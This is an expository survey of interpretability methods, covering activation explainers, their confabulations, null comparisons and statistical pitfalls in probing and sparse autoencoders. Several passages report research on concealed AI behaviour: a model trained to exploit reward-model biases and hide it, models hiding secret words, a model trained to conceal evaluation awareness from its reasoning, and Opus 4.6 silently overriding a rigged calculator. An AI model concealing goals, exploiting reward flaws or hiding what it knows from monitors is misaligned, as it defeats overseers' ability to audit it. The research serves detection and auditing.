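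The most convincing case involves a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript with a Russian reply, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Four transcripts with other languages showed the same early signs. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. The explanations had led to a prediction about something outside the model, which a search of the data could have refuted.

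### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent investigate a model with a known but hidden flaw. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented research documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. An agent succeeded if it discovered the root cause, that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited biases in reward models.

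Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. Typically, the agent prompted the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and then found NLA explanations that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

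The result has limits. The NLA started from the flawed model's own weights, which already encoded some of the content of the invented documents, so part of the verbaliser's answer may have come from those weights rather than from the activations. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, did not mention reward models. When agents could search the documents from the model's first training stage, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

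### False details

A confabulation is a fluent but false statement by an activation explainer. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text did not mention. It is typical for the explainer to get the subject right but a detail wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text supported claims about its general theme more often than claims about names or quotations.

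Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. Yet when another judge saw only the explanation and chose the text's true continuation from ten options, it was right 97% to 99% of the time. In one example, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was giving someone's real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

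The percentages may understate how accurate NLAs are. This scoring could count a correct claim about what the model predicts next as unsupported because the text does not state it, but that would not explain the invented names.

More training has not reduced false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved.

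*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) investigates why an explanation can contain false claims and still have a low reconstruction loss. Its test replaces one claim in an explanation with a false one and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. In a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, the reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, since a related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it, so it seems to depend mostly on the general subject matter.

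A false claim can even improve the score. If the verbaliser writes "silver" whenever an activation represents Tuesday, and the reconstructor learns to turn "silver" back into Tuesday, the reconstruction is accurate although the text is wrong. Dingeto found private codes of this kind in small artificial tests where the true content of every activation was known. A separately trained reconstructor has not learned the code, and using one reduced the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

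Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But a paraphrase could keep a code word such as "silver", and a multilingual reconstructor might also decode its French equivalent, so replacing the reconstructor is a stricter test.

Šekrst and Geld describe the underlying problem as confusing identification with description. A library's shelf mark is enough to find a book, but it doesn't describe the plot. Similarly, a successful reconstruction shows that the text is enough to pick out the activation, but not that it describes what the activation does.

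Better training can reduce confabulation. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual loss gives no reward for some true and useful statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly rules out up and down still leaves left and right, which average to zero. The reconstructor's best single guess is therefore zero, as it was before, and the explanation earns no extra reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards an explanation for narrowing down the possible activations, even if their average stays the same. On Gemma-3-12B, it reduced the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, with little change in how useful the explanations were.

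### Answers that come from the text alone

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. An explainer can reconstruct some of that text and answer questions from it, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. For example, an explainer asked whether the model thinks a user is angry might recover the words "I am furious" and answer yes. The answer may be right, but it isn't evidence that the model had formed a view of the user. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the conversation transcript alone is enough to solve existing benchmarks for activation explainers. The same evidence suggests that explainers often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's.

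A fair test needs an answer that the input text does not contain. In PersonaQA, researchers fine-tune a model on biographies of invented people, then give it only a person's name. When Karvonen and colleagues asked their oracles for details such as the person's favourite food, accuracy was about 14% for open models (5% without oracle training) and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

The Taboo models offer a similar test, as long as the prompt contains no hints. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs, without retraining, to twelve such models. The explanations included the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's, and recovered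 the word for most of the models. Subtraction suits this task because it should cancel much of what both models represent about the prompt. Explanations can evidently include some information that is absent from the text, but they often omit it.

Researchers can also reduce the incentive for text inversion during training. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had another model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. Replacing the old questions about system prompts with these new ones raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Further changes raised it to 0.44.

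On any real question, a researcher can give the same text to an ordinary language model and compare the answers. Bauer and colleagues asked why a target model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Their baseline was the target model's own answer after reading the full text. An oracle given activations from the last 50 tokens beat this baseline, scoring 2.10 out of 5. Its score fell to 1.26 when it was given only the last token's activation.

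### Answers without a reliable confidence

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when they have little information. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested ways to tell which answers are correct. They used the secret-word game with 20 possible words and collected 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The AUROC columns show how well each kind of confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

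| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, choice of 20 words | AUROC, written confidence | AUROC, agreement of 20 answers | AUROC, choice of 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote 100 almost every time it was asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, so these ratings were useless. Comparing the probabilities that the oracle assigned to the 20 candidate words measured confidence best. It also raised accuracy, because the oracle could no longer give a generic answer such as "secret" instead of the right word. The oracles therefore had more information than their free answers revealed. But this method needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret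 does not have.

Without a list, the auditor can ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least eight of ten samples shared. This raised accuracy on the secret-word game from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the cases and discarded more than half of those the oracle would have got right. Checking for agreement also does not catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

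An oracle can be biased toward one answer to yes-or-no questions. On a sycophancy task, one oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. The difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still gave an AUROC of 0.83, so researchers can learn more by comparing the two scores than by reading the answer.

### Blind spots for particular concepts

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make the oracle worse at finding what the model hides. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, trained oracles on the activations of different copies, and asked each oracle for the hidden word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different hidden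 word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same hidden word.

Some of the activations came from replies that gave hints, so the oracles may have guessed some words from the text. Such guesses could raise all three figures, but they do not explain why the oracles trained on the same secret did worst. A probe could still identify the word from these oracles' internal activations, so the information had reached them. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely to appear in the answer. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in every training activation but was never the answer to a question.

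The effect was smaller for copies trained to refuse requests for the word, and all the oracles did worse on these copies. The study covers one base model, but its results are a reason to include an oracle trained on the original model in any audit of a fine-tuned version.

### A test on a model with trained-in evaluation awareness

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses on 16 evaluations and flagged a transcript if any of the 50 NLA explanations referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. Making the evaluation prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate on evaluations.

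These results show that the explanations vary with something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this could be artificial wording or benchmark format, not a belief that the model is being tested. Devbunova found this confusion between format and purpose in experiments with probes.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model recognises a test, so Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained one to signal when it does (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning but to keep adding the symbol. The model added it when answering 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and in 15%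 of real user conversations. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset where this was tested.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested activation oracles, linear probes and the Jacobian lens, all built on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. Each figure is the median AUROC over four datasets for the best version of each method.

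| Method | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 |
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |
| Original model used as an oracle, without oracle training | 0.580 |

Even these modest figures are biased upward, because the researchers picked the best version after seeing the results. On one of the four datasets, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so success there is little evidence that a method can translate activations. On another, no method clearly beat guessing.

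The symbol is an imperfect label. It mostly tracked the cues of exam-style questions, and it rarely appeared in tests of AI agents, even when the prompt said that the task was an evaluation. The best readings also came from just before the model started to reason, when it may not yet have recognised the test. Donnelly and colleagues' results show that one oracle's answer about one conversation is weak evidence of what the model recognised. They do not contradict Anthropic's comparison of whole groups of transcripts, because Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs.

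### How to read an explanation

The evidence supports three rules, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues follow themselves. The first is to trust themes more than details. In the earlier example, the reference to Korean history was reliable but the title of the chronicle was not.

The second check is to look for claims that recur across tokens. When the researchers compared explanations for the last ten tokens of each text, true claims recurred more often than false ones. They applied this rule to a case where Opus 4.6 used a calculator tool rigged to return 492, but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Recurrence is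 only moderate evidence, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and the verbaliser can make the same mistake on each of them.

The third is to confirm the claim by another method. In the calculator case, the researchers traced which sparse autoencoder features contributed to the answer and found that the precomputed 491 outweighed the tool's result. A later section covers causal tests.

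If an explanation omits something, that is weak evidence that the model does not represent it. The relevant information may be in a different layer, as in the auditing benchmark, or the explainer may tend to miss it. In a staged blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility of a test in its output more often than the NLA's explanations indicated it.

### Can an opaque tool explain an opaque model?

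Activation explainers are language models, so they are as hard to understand as the models they describe. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles trade a mechanistic account for convenience. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the verbaliser may draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to add such conclusions. Šekrst and Geld therefore argue that NLAs bring back the problem they were supposed to solve, because researchers must now check a second model's account instead of the first model's account of itself.

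A researcher can test a claim without understanding the tool that produced it, as long as the claim leads to a prediction that can be checked without that tool. The claim about Russian did, and a search of the training data confirmed it. Simple tools can also mislead. For example, the top examples for a BERT neuron suggested a different meaning in each dataset.

This reply works less well for claims about beliefs and intentions, which are often what safety researchers most want to check. If the explanation is that the model thinks it is being tested, a researcher can make the prompt more realistic and see whether such explanations become rarer. But they would also become rarer if the activation represented only the format of the prompt. Until someone finds an experiment that distinguishes these possibilities, the researcher has to rely partly on the explainer's wording, which is a poor guide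 to details even when the source text is available to check them.

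## How can a real pattern be told from a spurious one?

Brain imaging, like activation explainers, can produce convincing evidence of a pattern that isn't there. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures many small volumes of tissue, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

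*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a copy of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some principal components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations were weak and, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests.

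The probe's success needs a different explanation. A dead salmon's brain contains no information about the photographs, but a random BERT still gives each word its own vector. The average activation therefore depends on which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" are more common in bad reviews. The probe may have found real information about the text, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

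### Comparing a model with random copies of itself

A null comparison runs the same analysis where the effect cannot exist. The salmon paper proposes running it on $B$ copies of the network with random weights. If $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of random copy $b$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If two of 20 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, $\hat p$ is 3/21, or 0.14. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

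The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with different results:

- **Sentiment.** Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers passed, and their advantage was much smaller than it had looked against guessing.
- **Places.** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from a small Pythia model's activations on place names. The final layers passed the test.

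The sentiment result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a test on 1,000 sentences can miss a modest difference.

In the places task, the random copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. The embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the activations after the random layers still predicted about 38%. Much of the apparent map of the world was therefore already in the embeddings. Because the embeddings had also learned from text, this comparison tests what the trained layers add. Testing what the whole model learned would require a copy with random embeddings as well.

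### How noise produces findings

Three calculations show how easily a researcher can find patterns in activations that have nothing to do with the labels.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 200 texts, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers, and labels them +1 or −1 at random. The probe separates them perfectly if it can find weights $w$ such that

$$x_i \cdot w = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 200.$$

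These are 200 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the points are in general position, which here means that no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every possible labelling. Each labelling has infinitely many solutions, because 3,896 dimensions remain free. With a constant term added, a probe can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194. The perfect training scores of the image-classifier probes described earlier were therefore to be expected.

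Searching through single coordinates also produces false positives. A 32-layer model with a width of 4,096 has 131,072 residual stream coordinates at each token. If none of them is related to the label and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, the search will produce 0.05 × 131,072, or about 6,550, false positives on average. Correlation between coordinates doesn't change this average, but it makes the count vary much more from one set of labels to another.

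Choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose the probes at all 32 layers of a model perform at chance on a test set of 100 items with two equally common labels. Each layer's accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/100}$, or 5 percentage points. If the accuracies are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest of the 32 averages about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, or about 60%. If a researcher had tested only that layer, 60 correct answers out of 100 would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. Neighbouring layers of a real model have similar activations, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

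### Control tasks

Test data shows whether a probe has merely memorised its training examples, but not how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

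| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Shrinking its hidden layer helped restrain it, but dropout, the most popular method for restraining a probe, did not work reliably.

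Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, so a probe can do well by remembering each word's usual tag.

A control task does not completely separate the probe's effect from that of the activations. The random tags depend on the word, and the activations contain information about the word, which affects how well the probe learns the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a probe that prompts a language model. The probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the methods compared, although another analysis in the same paper suggested the opposite.

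### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels among the texts leaves no rule to learn, not even one for each word. A researcher can do this many times, repeating the analysis after each shuffle, to see how high a score chance can produce. Each repeat must include every choice the researcher made in the original analysis. In the 32-layer example, each shuffled run would test all the layers and record the best score. Those best scores would average about 60%, so a real result of 62% would no longer look impressive.

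An ordinary shuffle also breaks the link between the labels and any confound, such as text length, so a probe that detects only length would beat the shuffled runs. Shuffling labels only among examples with the same value of the confound can fix this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning recovered it more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting only position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still beat it, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they detected more than position.

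### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A researcher can train an SAE on a network with random weights as a control, since an SAE has no labels to shuffle. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used a language model to write explanations for 100 features from each SAE, then scored the explanations with a test called fuzzing. A scorer model reads an explanation and some passages with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens.

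In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control that gave a word a new random embedding every time it appeared scored near chance. The explanations therefore depended on each word having a consistent vector, which a random network also provides. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low.

Heap and colleagues did find that features of trained and random networks differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained network the spread grew with depth, whereas features of random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, which leaves open that they do.

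Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion, accept the result but attribute part of the similarity between trained and random networks to the scoring. Random networks have many features that are active on only one word, such as "file", and these are very easy to explain. The thread quotes Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model. An SAE trained on a random version of that model also found many single-token features, but the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the others. This fits the difference in spread that Heap and colleagues measured, and suggests comparing trained and random networks on features that respond to more than one word.

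A test can also contain cues that reveal the correct answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. The software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number used for inactive passages, had an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

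A scorer may not use every cue available to it. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, but a Llama scorer's changed by only 0.001. Heap and colleagues also used a Llama scorer, and their control's near-chance result would be hard to explain if the scorer had been exploiting the marks. Single-token features therefore explain the overlap better than the marks do. Chen also found no proof that the cues had caused published comparisons to misrank features or SAEs.

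A more direct check is to give the scorer another feature's explanation. In Chen's tests on newly sampled text, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 from the real explanations and 0.013 from shuffled ones.

Scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the text collection, the sample of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. These choices moved the scores more than the SAE's architecture did, so scores from papers with different procedures are not comparable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAE features of an image model with human-labelled concepts. Several of its measures dropped sharply for untrained SAEs and for random activations, as a valid measure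 should, but another scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones.

### Random directions

A researcher can test a claim about a direction by comparing that direction with random ones, as Al Zami and colleagues did in their study of lie detection.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with versions that were kept partly random. They trained these SAEs on real models. In one version they froze the feature directions at random values, and in another they froze the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts with a few features,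 and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's output.

The result is a reason for caution about the measures, but the limit of 0.8 still lets training choose a large part of each direction. For example, if $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, then $0.8r + 0.6u$ satisfies the limit. The interpretability scores also came from single runs, so a gap of 0.03 could be noise.

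A random direction used as a baseline needs to resemble the direction being tested. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, so a direction sampled uniformly usually captures little of the variation and makes a weak baseline. Sampling from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations gives a stronger one. In steering experiments, the random direction also needs to have the same length as the one being tested.

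No single null comparison covers every mistake:

| Null comparison | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Overfitting, and picking the best of many results | Confounds in the examples |
| Control task | A probe that memorises words | Confounds unrelated to word identity |
| Random weights | Patterns already present in the words | Learned patterns that the model does not use |
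| Random rotation of the stream | False claims about single coordinates | False claims about directions |
| Random directions | Effects that almost any direction would have | Confounds in the examples |

The choice matters because some comparisons cannot expose a spurious probe. For example, rotating the activations, as in the fourth row, does not change the predictions of a linear probe with a squared penalty on its weights.

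### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 131,072 coordinates and a threshold of 0.05, a p-value must be below 0.05/131,072, or about 0.0000004, to count as significant. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses many real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

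$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05,$$

and keeps the first $k$ results. With 100 tests, for example, the tenth-smallest p-value has to be at most 0.005 for all ten to count. The guarantee is about 5% false findings on average, provided that the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

Corrections also affect how many random networks a researcher needs. To test 12 layers separately with Bonferroni's correction, each p-value must be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The formula for $\hat p$ cannot give a value that low with fewer than 239 random copies. A researcher can instead compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random copy. That is a single test, so 20 copies are enough to reach significance.

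### Fresh data

In the 32-layer example, the winning layer would average 60% on the items used to choose it but only 50% on new ones. The procedure for choosing a layer therefore keeps the test data for a single final run. If someone sees a disappointing test result and changes the analysis, the test set no longer gives an unbiased estimate.

Chen's study shows how to test an idea that came from looking at the data. After examining the fuzzing runs, Chen devised a rule that did not require the number of marks, and it scored 0.905. That score could have been inflated, because Chen had found the rule in the same data. Chen then left the rule unchanged, wrote down the test plan in advance, and ran the test on 500 other features. The rule scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

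### Repeated seeds and clustered intervals

A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data, and SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains each of four SAE variants with three seeds to separate differences between variants from differences between seeds. If the scores of two seeds of the same variant differ by 0.03, a gap of 0.02 between two variants could be due to the seeds. The researcher also has to repeat the step whose variation matters. Training a probe with ten seeds on one set of activations shows how stable the probe is, but not whether the result would hold for another sample of texts or another model.

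Confidence intervals are too narrow when they treat related examples as independent. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions ten times each and tests a detector on the 1,000 answers. If its accuracy is near 50% and the answers are independent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. But a detector that is right about one answer to a question is often right about the others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between its successes on two answers to the same question, the effective number of answers is

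$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1{,}000}{1 + (10 - 1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the effective sample size is about 182, and the standard error rises to 3.7 points. The researcher can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling whole questions. Each round draws 100 questions with replacement, keeps all ten answers to each, and recalculates the accuracy. The middle 95% of these accuracies gives the 95% confidence interval. The same method works for tokens, by resampling whole texts, and for rewordings, by resampling prompts with all their rewordings.

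### When several explanations fit equally well

A finding can pass all these tests and still not be the only explanation of the data. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if several values of it fit the available observations equally well, however many observations there are. The salmon paper argues that non-identifiability is the deeper problem in interpretability, because corrections and larger samples don't remove it.

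In the search for "hallucination neurons", for example, a 2025 study reported that a tiny share of a model's neurons could predict and influence when it would give false answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma-3-4B, which has 348,160 MLP neurons. It used logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets most weights to exactly zero, and selected the neurons whose weights were nonzero. Eight neurons were enough to detect false answers to biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.974.

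An L1 penalty selects arbitrarily among correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give identical predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2. If the activations instead differ slightly and one neuron fits the sample better, that neuron gets all the weight. An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, is 4, 4 and 2 for the same three pairs, so it favours sharing the weight equally.

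Cavus and colleagues found several signs that the selected neurons were interchangeable with others:

- Of 22 selected neurons across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had not selected.
- When the researchers resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the overlap between two selections, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either, averaged 0.45 to 0.69. For lists of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means that about six are the same.
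- At most a quarter of the selected neurons were also among the top neurons under an L2 penalty.
- Two of the question sets produced lists with no neuron in common, yet a probe trained on one set had an AUROC of 0.809 on the other.

The last result is the most informative. The activations contain a signal about false answers that carries over to new questions, but many neurons share it, and each run selects only a few of them. The evidence therefore supports saying that these neurons can be used to detect false answers, but not that they are the hallucination neurons.

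The study also compared switching off the selected neurons with switching off random neurons from the same layers. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% with the selected neurons off and to 48.2% with random neurons off. The reported significance test compared switching off the selected neurons with switching off none, so it does not show that the selected neurons mattered more than random ones. On biomedical questions in a related model, accuracy was 48.6% with no neurons off, 47.7% with the selected neurons off and 50.4% with random neurons off.

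When the data cannot separate the alternatives, the researcher can report the whole group, such as a cluster of correlated neurons, instead of one member. Sometimes a different experiment can separate them. The salmon paper gives a small example in which two neurons, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The output stays correct when either neuron is switched off alone, so switching off B suggests that A produces the output, while switching off A suggests that B does. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help.

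Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which an explanation that includes only B cannot predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only A, so only the explanation with both neurons remains. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

### Testing methods on systems whose workings are known

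A researcher can test a method on a system whose right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations by adding together features they had chosen, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some SAE direction matched it closely.

When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of these recovered only 3. The fourth kind, which keeps exactly the $k$ largest strengths for each activation, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

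The features that the SAEs found were mostly the most common ones. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the rare ones. The test is harsh in one respect, because it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 20%, compared with 3% to 14% for the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma-2-2B. But the near-perfect result in the simpler case shows that a high ratio alone does not make the features unrecoverable.

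Artificial data is built on its designer's assumptions, in this case that activations are sums of sparse directions. A method that fails on such data is unlikely to do better on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail if real activations have a different structure.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used popular neuroscience methods to analyse a simulation of a classic processor chip running three old video games. Engineers understand such a chip at every level, from its transistors to its overall logic, so Jonas and Kording could check each finding against how the chip works. The methods revealed structure in the data but did not show how the chip processes information.

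One analysis removed single transistors from a chip that ran video games and recorded which games still started. Some transistors were essential to only one game, even though they carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. A researcher who did not know the design might have wrongly concluded that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor".

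## Does the model use what the researcher has found?

A pattern in the activations can pass every null comparison and still have no effect on what the model does. A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about a concept, but not that any later layer uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a linguistic property, such as a verb's tense or the number of its subject, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. This held even when the models learned their word embeddings from scratch, so the information did not come from earlier training on another task.

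Information in the input can pass through a network unless something removes it. Suppose an activation has two entries and the output is three times the first. If the second entry records the tense, a probe can read the tense perfectly, but changing that entry doesn't affect the output. To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, a researcher has to change the activation and check whether the output changes.

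### Three interventions on one fact

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and 2 on "The Colosseum is in", recorded each time at the last token of the landmark's name. A single neuron rarely matters as much as it does in this example, but the same steps apply to an attention head, a whole layer or a direction.

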